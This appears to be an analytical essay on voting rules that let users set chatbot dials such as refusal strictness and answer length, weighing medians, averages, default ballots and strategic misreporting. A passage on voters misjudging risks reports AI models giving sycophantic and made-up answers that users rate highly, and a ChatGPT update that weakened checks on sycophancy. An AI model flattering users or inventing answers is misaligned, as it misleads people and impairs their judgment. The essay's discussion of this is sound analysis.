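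Ignoring the silent users lets 40 people choose the setting for 990. It also gives the fake accounts a fifth of the votes, though they make up only 1% of all accounts. If the 40 were a random sample, between 10 and 29 default ballots would be enough to counter the fake votes. But people who seek out a vote on refusal strictness probably care about it more than most users do, and may want a different setting. GPT-4o's history suggests how large the difference can be. OpenAI brought the model back after what it described as clear feedback from a subset of its paying users, and months later hardly anyone was choosing it.

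The developer can do better by inviting a random sample of accounts to vote. Suppose it invites 1,000 out of a million, and 10 of those invited are fake. If 400 real users and all 10 fake accounts vote, the fakes cast about 2.4% of the votes, and a default weight of 0.024 offsets them. Random invitations also make fraud harder, because a few thousand fake accounts could outnumber the real voters in an open vote, but only a few of them would receive a ballot in a random draw from a million accounts.

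A random sample of 400 is also large enough to be useful. If everyone in it replies honestly, its median will fall between the 45th and 55th percentiles of all users' peaks about 95% of the time. A fairly modest default weight of 0.1 can shift the result across the same range, so the sampling error is no worse than the intended effect of the default ballots.

Invited users who don't reply are still a problem, because they are silent users too. If 590 of the 990 real users don't reply, the developer has to assume that they are much like those who did. With 1% of accounts fake, it can have both safety and liveness without that assumption only if slightly more than half of the people it invited reply. That response rate would be hard to reach in a survey about chatbot settings, but the developer could pay people to answer, and it would need to pay only about a thousand.

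## When a default improves or worsens the result for users

A developer might add default ballots because of fake accounts, or because it believes its default would serve users better than the setting they would vote for. Whether that belief could be right depends on how one measures harm to users and whether everyone the setting affects has voted.

### Total distance from users' peaks

The usual measure is the sum of the distances between the dial and each user's peak. The table shows this sum for the nine users with peaks 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the distance from the dial to the farthest peak.

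| Setting | How the group could reach it | Total distance | Farthest user's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Plain median | 22 | 5 |
| 5 | Halfway between the lowest and highest peaks | 23 | 4 |
| 6 | Two default ballots at 7 | 24 | 5 |
| 7 | Four default ballots at 7 | 27 | 6 |

No setting has a lower total distance from users' preferred settings than the median, 4. Raising the dial from 4 to 5 moves it a point further from five users and a point closer to the other four, so the total rises by one. Lowering it from 4 also moves it further from five users and closer to four. Raising it from 6 to 7 moves it further from six users and closer to three, which adds three to the total.

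So if everyone affected votes honestly on a single dial, default ballots can raise the total but cannot reduce it. They change nothing if the default equals the median.

This measure gives every point the same weight for all users, whether the setting is too lax or too strict, which may be wrong for refusals. Suppose each point too lax harms users twice as much as each point too strict. The weighted total is then lowest anywhere from 6 to 7, and the default ballots put the dial in that range. But the developer could also reach that range without a default by always taking the sixth-lowest of the nine ballots. That rule would still minimize the weighted total if the users' peaks changed, while ballots fixed at 7 might not.

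### The worst case for a given default weight

The possible increase in the total depends on the default weight c. Suppose the default ballots raise the dial by D points, from the users' median to r. At least half of the (1 + c)n ballots must be at r or above. At most cn of those are default ballots, so at least

(1 + c)n/2 − cn = (1 − c)n/2

belong to users. The dial has moved D points closer to each of these users. It has moved at most D points away from each of the others, who number at most (1 + c)n/2.

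The ratio between the two totals is largest when the first group's peaks are all exactly at r and the second group's are all at the old median. The total is then (1 + c)nD/2 at r and (1 − c)nD/2 at the median, so the ratio is

(1 + c) / (1 − c).

The total distance between the result and users' preferred settings can be up to 1.5 times the lowest possible total when the default has a weight of 0.2, and up to three times when the weight is 0.5. For example, suppose 750 of 1,001 users want a setting of 2, the other 251 want 7, and the developer adds 500 default ballots at 7. Lowering the setting would take 751 users, so it stays at 7. The total distance is then 3,750, compared with 1,255 at a setting of 2.

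Most cases are much milder than the worst case. For the nine users, two default ballots raise the total distance by 9%, compared with a worst case of 57% for that weight. A default close to the users' median also does little damage, because no user's distance from the result can grow by more than the gap between the default and that median.

### The worst-off user

A group might instead want to set the dial as close as possible to the peak of its worst-off member. For the nine users, the best setting is 5, halfway between the lowest and highest peaks, because no user's peak is more than four points away. The plain median is five points away from the user with peak 9.

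On this measure a default can help. Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design*, studied where to build a facility when people may lie about where they want it. They gave the designer a prediction of the best location, made before anyone reports a preference. Treating a developer's default as such a prediction is an inference, and it only makes sense if the developer chose the default by estimating what would serve users best, not to avoid complaints.

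For locations on a line, their mechanism is the target rule with the prediction as its target, so the dial moves away from the prediction only if all users prefer settings on the same side of it.

A correct prediction is the midpoint between the lowest and highest peaks, so the rule keeps it and the worst-off user is as close to the setting as possible. If the prediction is wrong, the dial stays between those two peaks, so no user is further from it than the gap between them, which is eight points for the nine users. The best possible distance for the worst-off user is half that gap, so a wrong prediction at most doubles it. Without a prediction, no strategyproof rule that avoids chance can guarantee anything better than doubling, so using one doesn't weaken the worst-case guarantee.

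In *Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction*, Chan, Lin and Wang (2025) worked out the cases in between. Let η be the prediction's distance from the best setting, divided by the worst-off user's distance at that best setting. Under the target rule, the worst-off user's distance is at most 1 + min(1, η) times what it is at the best setting. For the nine users, a default of 7 is two points from the best setting of 5, so η is 2/4 and the bound is 1.5 times four points, or six, which is the distance between 7 and the user with peak 1. Chan and colleagues proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better bound at any η, and that every other such rule either gives up the benefit of a good prediction or risks unlimited relative harm from a bad one.

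A moderate default weight therefore gives the worst-off user no better guarantee than the plain median. Suppose 1,000 users want 4, one wants 10, and the default is 7, the midpoint. With 200 default ballots, the dial goes to 4, six points from what the last user wants. The target rule keeps the dial at 7, three points from what each user wants, but raises the total distance from 6 to 3,003. Few people would accept that increase in a consumer chatbot to bring the dial three points closer to one user's choice.

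The advantage also disappears if the measure ignores a few extreme users, as a developer might want to do with joke ballots. *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) proves this with an example like this one. Two users want 0, five want 5, two want 10, and the measure ignores the two users farthest from the chosen setting. The best settings are 2.5 and 7.5. To stay below twice the best possible distance, a rule must choose something strictly between 0 and 5, or strictly between 5 and 10. Suppose it chooses 3. If the two users at 10 now want 5 instead, a strategyproof rule has to stay at 3, because their ballots are still above it. Seven of the nine users now want 5, so the best possible distance is zero, but the rule's distance is two.

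Leaving out extreme users has the opposite effect on total distance. The plain median's total can then exceed the lowest possible total, by up to a third with nine users and two left out. Deligkas and colleagues give a strategyproof rule that reaches the lowest total when its prediction is good, but a bad prediction can make the total 2.5 times the lowest.

On a dial with fixed ends, an extreme default can leave some users far from the setting they want. Walsh (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location using Predictions*, measures the worst-off user's benefit, which on a dial from 0 to 10 would be 10 minus the distance between her preferred setting and the chosen one. If one user wants 0, another wants 10 and the default is 0, the target rule stays at 0 and the second user's benefit is zero. A setting of 5 would have given each of them 5. Walsh proposes capping the default. If the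 rule treats anything below 2 as 2 and anything above 8 as 8, the worst-off user always gets at least a third of the best possible benefit. When an extreme default was right, capping it reduces that benefit by at most about 11%.

Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Shahkarami (2024) show in *Randomized Strategic Facility Location with Predictions* that there are limits to how much a developer can improve the result by predicting every user's peak, even with a rule that uses chance. For any δ up to 0.5, a truthful rule that keeps the worst-off user's expected distance within 1 + δ times the best possible when the predictions are right cannot guarantee better than 2 − δ times the best possible when they are wrong. More data about users may make the predictions more accurate, but it does not improve this trade-off.

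### Two dials and total distance

With two dials, default ballots can reduce even the total distance. Agrawal and colleagues measure the straight-line distance between a user's favorite pair of values and the chosen pair. Suppose 251 users want a refusal strictness of 4 and a verbosity of 5, 250 want 6 and 5, and 500 want 5 and 6. The medians are 5 and 5, one point from every user's favorite pair, so the total is 1,001. Choosing 5 and 6 would reduce it to about 709. Two default ballots for that pair are enough to move the verbosity median to 6.

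Agrawal and colleagues found that when a developer adds cn default ballots and takes the median on each dial, the total is at most √(2c² + 2)/(1 + c) times the best possible if the prediction is accurate. The total is at most √(2c² + 2)/(1 − c) times the best possible no matter how inaccurate the prediction is. They also proved that no strategyproof rule that treats users alike and doesn't use randomness offers a better trade-off between these two bounds.

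| Default weight (c) | One dial, any default | Two dials, accurate default | Two dials, any default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| 0.2 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.33 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 1.05 | 3.16 |

At a weight of 0.5, a good default nearly removes the loss, but a bad one can more than triple the total. A weight of 0.1 or 0.2 looks more sensible for a developer who is only fairly confident. *Mechanism design augmented with output advice* (2024) bounds the result by the quality of the recommended default. If the default alone would give 1.1 times the best total, the vote gives at most 1.1 × √2, or about 1.56, times the best total.

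Randomness improves the two-dial result slightly. Barak (2026), in *Facility Location Mechanism Design*, rotates the two axes by a random angle, takes the median along each new axis, and rotates the result back. Without a prediction, the expected total is at most 4/π, or about 1.27, times the best possible total, instead of 1.41 times. At a default weight of 0.1, the two guarantees become 1.27 and 1.56, instead of 1.29 and 1.58. This gain seems too small to justify the difficulty of explaining to users why the developer took medians of random mixtures of strictness and verbosity.

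These two-dial gains all depend on measuring distance in a straight line. If a user's dissatisfaction is instead the sum of the points she loses on each dial, the separate medians already minimize total dissatisfaction, and default ballots again cannot help. For two settings as different as strictness and verbosity, adding the points seems at least as natural as using straight-line distance.

### When the voters are few or unrepresentative

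So far the ballots have come from everyone affected. If only some people vote, their median is an estimate of everyone's median, and a default might improve the estimate.

*Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) gives the approximate variance of the median of a random sample as 1/(4nf²), where n is the number of voters and f is the density of peaks around the true median. If peaks are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the typical error is about one point with 25 voters, half a point with 100 and 0.16 points with 1,001. A default based on careful earlier surveys could easily be more accurate than 25 ballots, but it is unlikely to add much to 1,001. Evidence from an old survey does not grow when more people vote, so a developer who relies on it should keep the number of default ballots fixed and let the default weight fall as turnout rises.

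Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, studied fixed ballots as a purely statistical tool. When voters' peaks are spread symmetrically and the number of voters is even, adding one fixed ballot anywhere gives an average squared error no higher than that of the lower or upper middle ballot, and usually lower. Adding more fixed ballots can help or hurt. With n voters and n − 1 fixed ballots at one point, the estimate beats the median if the true center is at that point and does worse if the center is far from it.

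More voters do not help if the people who vote differ from the people who don't. Suppose nine voters have a median of 4, and two default ballots at 7 raise it to 6. This corrects the error if the median of everyone affected is 6, but triples the error, from 1 to 3, if that median is 3. The developer therefore needs evidence about the users who didn't vote before it adds any ballots, and with that evidence it could often count those users directly.

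Cohensius and colleagues propose another remedy, in which each person who does not vote passes her vote to the voter whose position is closest to hers. The weighted median is then always the ballot nearest the true median, however skewed the group of voters is. This method needs no default, but nonvoters must choose a proxy, and people who ignore a ballot may ignore that request too.

### When voters misjudge the risks

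Users may also vote for a setting that harms them because they do not see the harm. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* found that users were more satisfied with hallucinated (plausible but made-up) answers than with refusals. A user who cannot spot a made-up answer would probably report too low a peak for refusal strictness. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user, about 9% higher in quality than other answers, although these can impair users' judgment.

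In an April 2025 update of ChatGPT, OpenAI added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The case shows that a developer can have good reason to distrust a simple count of what users like, although these ratings were not votes on a behavior setting.

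However, default ballots are a crude way to deal with users' ignorance. If the developer has test results showing how often a lax model makes things up, it can publish them with the ballot and let users decide how to vote. If informed users still prefer a lax model, the evidence gives the developer no reason to overrule them for their own sake. Default ballots are easier to defend when the developer cannot publish the evidence, for instance because it describes a working attack on the model.

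The default may also be counted twice. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that the way a chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people judged the response to be, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. The paper concludes that what models do shapes what users think models should do. If so, users who are used to a default of 7 will report peaks closer to 7, and the default will influence the vote before the developer adds any ballots. But the result may only mean that people disliked certain kinds of refusal, whatever they were used to.

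### Harm to people without a vote

The strongest argument for moving the setting away from the users' median is that it also affects people who never use the model. If a lax model helps a user write a convincing scam, the victim had no say in how strict the model was. All the measures so far leave out people who don't use the model.

Fixed ballots can represent people who are affected by a setting but don't vote on it. Caragiannis and colleagues mention that in a vote on a building's temperature, the fixed ballots could represent society's preferences about energy use. Suppose the nine users' answers also affect four outsiders, who would all choose a refusal strictness of 9. Adding four fixed ballots at 9 moves the result from the users' own median of 4 to 7, the median of all thirteen peaks. The total distance to those peaks is 35 at a setting of 7, compared with 42 at 4.

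Four default ballots at 7 would produce the same result, but ballots that represent outsiders should be set at the outsiders' peak. If the users became more cautious, with peaks at 2, 3, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9, their own median would be 8. Two default ballots at 7 would lower the dial to 7, further from what the outsiders want, while two ballots at 9 would leave it at 8.

One reply is that a floor, rather than extra ballots, should protect outsiders from harm. This is right when the harm is severe. If a setting below 5 would put lives at risk, a floor at 5 would rule it out however users voted. The four fixed ballots at 9 might not, because nine users who all voted for 2 would bring the median down to 2.

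The reply is weaker for harm that grows gradually. If the users' median is 4, a floor at 3 does nothing for outsiders, even if the outsiders would be much better off at 7. Raising the floor to 7 gives the lowest total distance in that case, but if all nine users wanted 2, the total would be 53, compared with 28 at a setting of 2. The four ballots at 9 produce the lowest total in both cases because their effect depends on what the users want. This is an advantage only if distance is a fair measure of the outsiders' harm, as it might be when a model's long answers clutter a shared forum.

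A developer can also use both, setting a floor where harm becomes unacceptable and adding fixed ballots for the milder harm above it. It is hard to decide how many ballots outsiders should get and which setting those ballots should favor. Outsiders do not always want a stricter model, since a patient may suffer if a nurse's AI assistant refuses to answer. A developer that guesses what they want may also guess in its own favor. If it can identify the people affected, it would do better to survey a sample of them and count their answers as ordinary ballots.

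## Averaging the ballots instead of taking the median

A developer that wants its default to influence the result without deciding it could take an average instead of a median. It would add up the users' reports, add its default once for each of the k default ballots, and divide by the number of ballots:

result = (p₁ + … + pₙ + kd) / (n + k).

The peaks of the nine users (1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9) average 42/9, or 4.67. Adding four default ballots at 7 raises the average to 70/13, or 5.38, and the median from 4 to 7. The default therefore shifts the result less under averaging if everyone reports honestly, but averaging gives people reasons to misreport their peaks.

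### The case for averaging

Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, argue that majority voting can leave a large minority with nothing. In one of their examples, a community divides its school budget between Arabic and Hebrew schools, and every family cares about only one type. A majority vote funds only the majority's schools, although both groups pay the taxes. When ballots are averaged, every ballot moves the result. Some tax systems already work this way. Households in Ontario could choose whether their property tax went to the public school board or a separate one, so the overall split was an average of their choices, weighted by the tax each paid.

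Averaging has the clearest advantage on a dial when users are sharply divided. If 500 users want a refusal strictness of 2 and 501 want 8, the median is 8, but it falls to 2 if one user switches from 8 to 2. The average is about 5 in both cases and moves by less than a hundredth of a point. The total distance from users' preferred settings is almost the same at 5 as at 8, but the farthest any user is from their preferred setting is about three points at 5, compared with six at 8.

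### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

With thirteen ballots, each point a user adds to her report raises the average by a thirteenth of a point. If every user reports honestly, the average is 5.38. If the others stay honest, the user with peak 6 can raise it to 5.69 by reporting 10, and the user with peak 4 can lower it to 5.08 by reporting 0, so each can bring the result closer to her peak by misreporting.

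The developer can also exaggerate when ballots are averaged. If users vote honestly, a developer that wants 7 would do better to announce a default of 10, which raises the result to 6.31. Under a median, its best default is 7.

Exaggeration also takes influence away from people who answer the question as asked. If only the four users with peaks above 5 exaggerate, reporting 10, the result is 6.15. If only the other five exaggerate, reporting 0, it is 4.46. A group that organizes its members or understands the rule better can therefore move the dial by most of a point.

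Dropping the highest and lowest reports before averaging does not solve the problem. Without a default, the nine users' result is then 4.57. The user with peak 6 can still raise it to 5 by reporting 10, because the rule then drops her report and keeps the 9 it would otherwise have dropped.

### When everyone exaggerates

Renault and Trannoy worked out the result when all users vote strategically and there is no default. Adding a default requires only a small extension of their argument, since the default ballots act like k voters who never change their reports.

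Suppose the result has settled at r, and no user can do better by changing only her own report. A user with a peak above r would like to raise the result, so she must already be reporting 10. A user with a peak below r must already be reporting 0. If j users have peaks above r and nobody's peak is exactly r, then

r = (10j + kd) / (n + k).

(On a dial from 0 to 1, the 10 becomes a 1.) With nine users and four default ballots at 7, the formula gives ten possible results, one for each j from 0 to 9: 2.15, 2.92, 3.69, 4.46, 5.23, 6.00, 6.77, 7.54, 8.31 and 9.08. Only 5.23 fits the users' peaks, because it requires exactly four users to want more than 5.23, and four do. A result of 4.46 would require exactly three users to want more than 4.46, but four do.

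These ten values act as fixed ballots. The n − j lower peaks and the j + 1 fixed ballots from the lowest up to r make n + 1 ballots at or below r. The j higher peaks and the n − j + 1 fixed ballots from r upward make n + 1 ballots at or above it. So r is the median of the 2n + 1 ballots, as in Moulin's theorem. If a user's peak is exactly r, she may report a value between 0 and 10 to keep the result there, and a similar count shows that r is still the median.

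| Rule | Result if all nine users are honest | Result if all nine vote strategically |
|---|---|---|
| Plain median | 4 | 4 |
| Median with four default ballots at 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average of the users' reports | 4.67 | 4.44 |
| Average with four default ballots at 7 | 5.38 | 5.23 |

The strategic results are close to the honest ones here, but exaggeration can still do harm because each user has to guess which side of her peak the result will fall on, and some will guess wrong or not try. A developer that likes the strategic result can get it more directly by publishing the ten fixed ballots, asking users for their peaks and taking the median of all nineteen. Honest reporting is then every user's best choice.

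Averaging also prevents any number of users from completely outvoting the default, which they can do under the median. With four default ballots at 7, nine users who all want 1 get 1 under the median. Under the average, the lowest result they can produce is 2.15, by all reporting 0, and the highest is 9.08, by all reporting 10. Even so, the default moves the result for these nine users less under averaging than under the median.

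The average without a default does not have this defect. Rollmann reports in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that when users vote strategically on one dimension, this average has a single stable outcome, which is efficient, while the median has several, some of them inefficient. For example, if all nine users report 9, no single user can change the median, even if all of them want less. Users seem unlikely to vote that way, though, because under the median an honest report never gives a user a worse result than a dishonest one.

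### Which minorities gain

Strategic voting also weakens the protection that averaging would otherwise give minorities. Suppose 900 users want 3 and 100 want 10. The honest average is 3.7. If the 100 still report 10, the 900 can cancel their influence by reporting about 2.22 on average, which brings the result back to 3.

In the model Renault and Trannoy use, a minority on the high side of the dial is sure to gain from a switch to averaging if its share of the voters, converted to a position on the dial, lies between the median of all voters and the minority's own median. When 540 users want 4 and 461 want 8, the minority has 46% of the votes, which corresponds to 4.6 on the dial. That is between 4 and 8, so the minority gains, and averaging with strategic voters gives 4.6 instead of the median of 4. A minority of 10% corresponds to only 1, which is below the majority's 3, so it does not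 meet the condition.

Strategic averaging even leaves some minorities worse off than the median does. Suppose 350 users want 2, 550 want 7 and 100 want 10. The median is 7, but strategic averaging gives 6.5, which is further from the 10 that the last group wants. With equal votes and no default, a strategic average is never further from the middle of the dial than the median. It therefore helps minorities on the opposite side of the middle from the majority, and can hurt minorities on the majority's side who are more extreme.

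Renault and Trannoy also consider limiting the reports people may submit. If reports had to lie between 2 and 8, the nine users would have less room to exaggerate, and their strategic average would be 4.67, which happens to equal their honest average. However, they could never get a setting below 2, even if all of them wanted it.

### Evenly spread fixed ballots

When k is zero, the fixed ballots behind a strategic average are spread evenly from one end of the dial to the other. For nine users, they are at 0, 1.11, 2.22 and so on up to 10, and the median of all nineteen ballots is 4.44. In a large group, the setting, as a fraction of the dial, equals the share of users who want more than that setting, so at 4.4 about 44% of users want more.

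Instead of choosing a default, a developer can spread the fixed ballots evenly across the dial. This favors neither end, and nobody has to decide which value deserves extra weight. When 500 users want 2 and 501 want 8, two default ballots can put the result anywhere between those values, depending on the default, while evenly spread ballots put it at 5.

The best argument for them is proportionality. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues call a rule for dividing a budget proportional if, whenever each voter wants the whole budget to go to a single project, each project's share of the budget equals its share of the voters. If 100 voters want everything spent on one project and 99 on another, the plain median gives the first project the whole budget, while a proportional rule splits it almost equally.

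With two projects, this is a vote on a single dial. Freeman and colleagues prove that evenly spread fixed ballots give the only strategyproof and proportional rule that treats voters alike and whose result never jumps when a report changes slightly. The proof resembles the test votes described earlier, in which every user reports either 0 or 10 and each result reveals one fixed ballot. If six of nine users report 10, proportionality requires a result of 6.67, so one fixed ballot must be at 6.67. The other test votes determine the remaining fixed ballots.

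A second argument uses squared distances, which give more weight to users who are far from the setting. The sum of squared distances is lowest at the average of the peaks, but no strategyproof rule always returns that average. Suppose a developer knows nothing about its users and treats every value on the dial as equally likely to be any user's peak. It can then work out the best place for each fixed ballot. Let x be the fixed ballot that decides the result when j of the n users want more than x and the others want less. On average, the peaks above x are halfway between x and 10, and those below are halfway between 0 and x. The expected average of all the peaks is therefore

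x/2 + 5j/n.

The best x equals this average, so x = 10j/n, which gives the evenly spread ballots. A developer with good survey data would start from a different distribution of peaks and get different fixed ballots, so the result applies to a developer that knows very little.

Evenly spread ballots also keep the result fairly close to the honest average. Freeman and colleagues cite a proof by Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah that no other placement of fixed ballots stays closer to it in the worst case. In later work on large groups, Renault and Trannoy found that if the average peak is in the middle of the scale, strategic averaging gives a result within about a fifth of the scale's length of that average, or two points on a dial from 0 to 10. The gap can be that large. If 71% of users want 7.1 and the rest want 0, the honest average is about 5 and the strategic result is 7.1. When the honest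 average is 5, the median could be anywhere on the dial.

The main weakness is that the result depends on where the dial ends. Suppose the developer extends the dial from 10 to 20 and no user changes her ballot. The fixed ballots spread out to 20, and the nine users' result rises from 4.44 to 6.67, while the plain median stays at 4. This matters little for refusal strictness if the dial measures the share of borderline requests that the model declines, because 0% and 100% are natural ends. Answer length has no natural maximum, so the developer would have to choose one, and that choice could influence the result as much as a default would.

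### What people do in experiments

In theory, people will exaggerate under an average and have no reason to do so under a median. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, tested this with 120 participants, mainly students in Karlsruhe, Germany. Groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. The researchers assigned each participant a favorite division and paid her more the closer the group's result came to it. Half the groups averaged their proposals, while the other half took the median for each project and scaled the three medians to add up to 100. Each group voted 24 times, and in nine of those rounds the participants knew one another's favorite divisions.

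| Outcome | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that were honest | 6% | 19% |
| Efficient results when participants knew everyone's favorites | 65% | 89% |
| Mean payoff per round, in the experiment's currency | 33.3 | 39.3 |

People quickly learned to exaggerate when their votes were averaged. When they knew only their own favorite, the share of honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, excluding one role in which honesty was the predicted strategy. Across all rounds, 36% of votes under the average matched the predicted strategy exactly, and nearly half were at or close to it.

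The result for the median is more surprising, because four out of five votes were dishonest. One reason is that a false report often leaves the voter no worse off. In the nine-user example, the user with peak 9 gets a median of 4 whether she reports 4, 9 or 10. Puppe and Rollmann found that 60% of votes under the median were best responses if the others were honest, even though most of these votes were not honest. When participants knew everyone's favorites, those in a position to decide the result voted honestly 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the rest. Some participants wrote afterward that they misreported to irritate the others.

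The experiment is an imperfect test of voting on one dial because, with three projects, the scaled medians are not fully strategyproof. In two of the four sets of favorites, one participant could have gained by lying, although none of them discovered how. But Puppe and Rollmann report that a 2014 experiment by Block, which compared the two rules on one dimension, also found many people choosing a harmless false report under the median. A developer should therefore be careful about treating median ballots as a survey of what users want, since users may not vote honestly even when honesty is their best choice.

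People may vote less strategically outside the laboratory. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, let students divide real money between a campus bike shop and a garden project, which is a choice on one dial. They saw much less strategic voting than in laboratory experiments. They also expected more people to vote under the average than under the median, because every vote visibly changes the average. Turnout was slightly higher under the average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

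That is somewhat reassuring for a developer that prefers an average. A vote on answer length might attract mostly honest reports, at least at first. Relying on honest reports would be riskier in a vote on refusal strictness, where organized groups have stronger reasons to learn how the rule works.

### When reports have no upper limit

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a proposal for AI systems that averages people's moral views. The Moral Machine project had asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Other researchers then proposed describing each person's views as a list of weights on features of the outcomes, such as the victims' ages, and averaging the lists. The car would choose whichever outcome scored higher on the averaged weights.

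Feffer and colleagues model the population as a majority and a minority, each with uniform views. They treat each list of weights as an arrow. Only the arrow's direction matters, and two groups disagree more often when the angle between their arrows is wider. They then count how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree.

Even when everyone reports honestly, the minority wins less than its share of the disputes. In this model, if the arrow of a 30% minority is at right angles to the majority's, the minority wins about 26% of the disputes. If the angle is 150 degrees, it wins about 13%.

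When the groups report strategically, the majority can offset whatever the minority reports by tilting its own report the other way until the average points exactly where the majority wants. In the right-angle case, if the minority reports honestly, a tilt of about 25 degrees is enough. So the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome where neither group randomizes its report. In some cases no such outcome exists, because whatever the two groups report, at least one could do better by changing its report.

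A dial differs from an arrow because it has ends. The 900 users who wanted 3 could cancel the other 100 votes by reporting less than 3. If they had wanted 0, they could not have gone any lower, and the minority would have moved the result to 1. An arrow can always turn further, so a majority can always offset the minority's votes. A developer that averages people's views on many features at once therefore cannot rely on the protection that averaging gives some minorities on a single dial.

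### Ignoring extreme ballots

*Peak-Robust Voting Rules* gives a recent argument for the median that does not depend on strategic voting. It treats the users' peaks as data and applies two tests from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some data are extreme or some assumptions are wrong.

Users tell the developer their peaks but not how they rank the other values. A rule passes the first test if, whatever those rankings are, the value it chooses would not lose a majority vote to any value it rejects. It passes the second test if the result stays the same when the lowest and highest peaks change but the peaks in between do not. The paper proves, without assuming strategyproofness, that the plain median is the only efficient rule that passes both tests when the number of voters is odd.

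The nine users' honest average of 4.67 would lose a majority vote to 4, and it moves whenever the user with peak 9 changes her report. Evenly spread default ballots give 4.44, which would also lose to 4. With four default ballots at 7, the most extreme peaks don't affect the result, but that result is 7, and six of the nine users prefer 6.

The paper also discusses a test by Kiguchi and Noguchi, which requires the result to move when every user's peak moves one step in the same direction. If all nine users' peaks rose by one point, the plain median would rise from 4 to 5. With four default ballots at 7, the result would stay at 7, so the median with default ballots fails the test.

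These are good arguments against default ballots as well as against averaging, but the second test is partly circular. Although extreme values in statistics are often mistakes, one in a vote on refusal strictness may come from a hospital pharmacist who has seen what a made-up dosage can do. People who favor averaging want her distance from the others to count, but averaging gives her 10 the same weight as a 10 from a user who wants 6 and exaggerates.

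## When users gain by misreporting

Under a median with fixed ballots, a user cannot gain by exaggerating, though she can under an average. This guarantee requires every user's preference to have a single peak and the developer to fix its ballots before seeing any reports. It does not cover changes in the peaks themselves, so a developer can influence even an honest vote if showing users its default changes what they want.

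### Users with two peaks

Suppose the user with peak 1 wants either a full answer or a clear refusal and dislikes the watered-down answers in between. She likes 1 best but prefers 6 to 4. Without default ballots, the median is 4 if all nine users report honestly. If she reports 10 instead, the ballots become 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the median rises to 6, which she prefers. The proof that honesty is best doesn't cover her, because it assumes that moving the result further from her peak makes her worse off.

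Her lie does less damage than it might seem, because she and the users with peaks 6, 7, 8 and 9 all prefer 6 to 4, and those five are a majority. It does more harm to a developer that reads the ballots as a survey, since her 10 looks like a vote for caution even though she wants the model to answer nearly everything.

With four default ballots at 7, the result is 7 whether she reports 1 or 10. But those ballots could also let another user gain by misreporting. If the user with peak 8 preferred 6 to 7, she could lower the dial from 7 to 6 by reporting 0.

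The problem is general. *Facility location with double-peaked preference* (2015) considers people who each have two preferred locations, one on either side of where they live, such as someone who wants a bus stop near her home but not outside her door. With these preferences, no rule that picks the report at a given place in the order, such as the middle one, is still strategyproof.

In a large group, one user who misreports can rarely move the median much unless the votes are clustered around two distant settings. That pattern is likely if many users dislike the middle.

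Default ballots can cause a worse problem in such a group, a setting that every user likes less than another. Suppose five of the nine users like 0 best and 10 second, and the other four like 10 best. The plain median is 0. Two default ballots at 7 move the dial to 7, although all nine users prefer 10. The plain median of an odd number of users can't do this, because its result is always some user's favorite. Arribillaga and Massó point out that when users may hold any preferences, every median rule with a fixed ballot strictly between the ends of the dial is inefficient in some votes.

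### Whether real preferences have one peak

Research on refusals is fairly reassuring, because it suggests that a clean refusal is unlikely to be many people's second choice. *Let Them Down Easy!* compared five kinds of response, which run roughly from refusal to compliance: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of related information, a vague partial answer and a full answer. The 480 participants' average ratings rose in that order, except that refusals with reasons scored slightly above offers of related information. Flat refusals lowered positive ratings more than twice as much as partial answers did. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways models decline requests, cites an earlier study in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones.

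Averages can hide two-peaked preferences, though. Suppose six people out of ten give a refusal 1 point, a partial answer 4 and a full answer 7, while the other four give them 5, 3 and 6. The averages rise steadily, from 2.6 to 3.6 to 6.6, even though four people in ten like the partial answer least. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, each participant saw each kind of refusal only once, each on a different type of sensitive request, so we can infer little from the results about how any one person ranks them. The partial answers were also written to look cooperative while leaving out the details, so participants who didn't notice the omission had no reason to object to it.

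Whether a user's preference has one peak or two can depend on what the middle of the dial means. A user who hates vague answers will dislike a setting of 5 if it means a vague answer to every borderline request. She never gets a vague answer if 5 instead means that the model declines the riskier half of those requests and fully answers the rest. Raising the dial then makes the model decline more requests, starting with the riskiest ones it still answers. Her preference has a single peak as long as, whenever she wants the model to refuse a request, she also wants it to refuse every riskier one. That seems true of most people, so a developer could probably avoid many two-peaked preferences by defining the dial this way.

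There is less evidence on length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length influenced participants' ratings of AI responses more than any other feature did. It mattered less to people who had more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations. A developer can therefore learn something about what people reward from what they ask for. But the study estimates a single weight for length for each person, so, like the main model used by Fradkin and colleagues, it can't detect someone who likes both short and long answers but dislikes medium ones.

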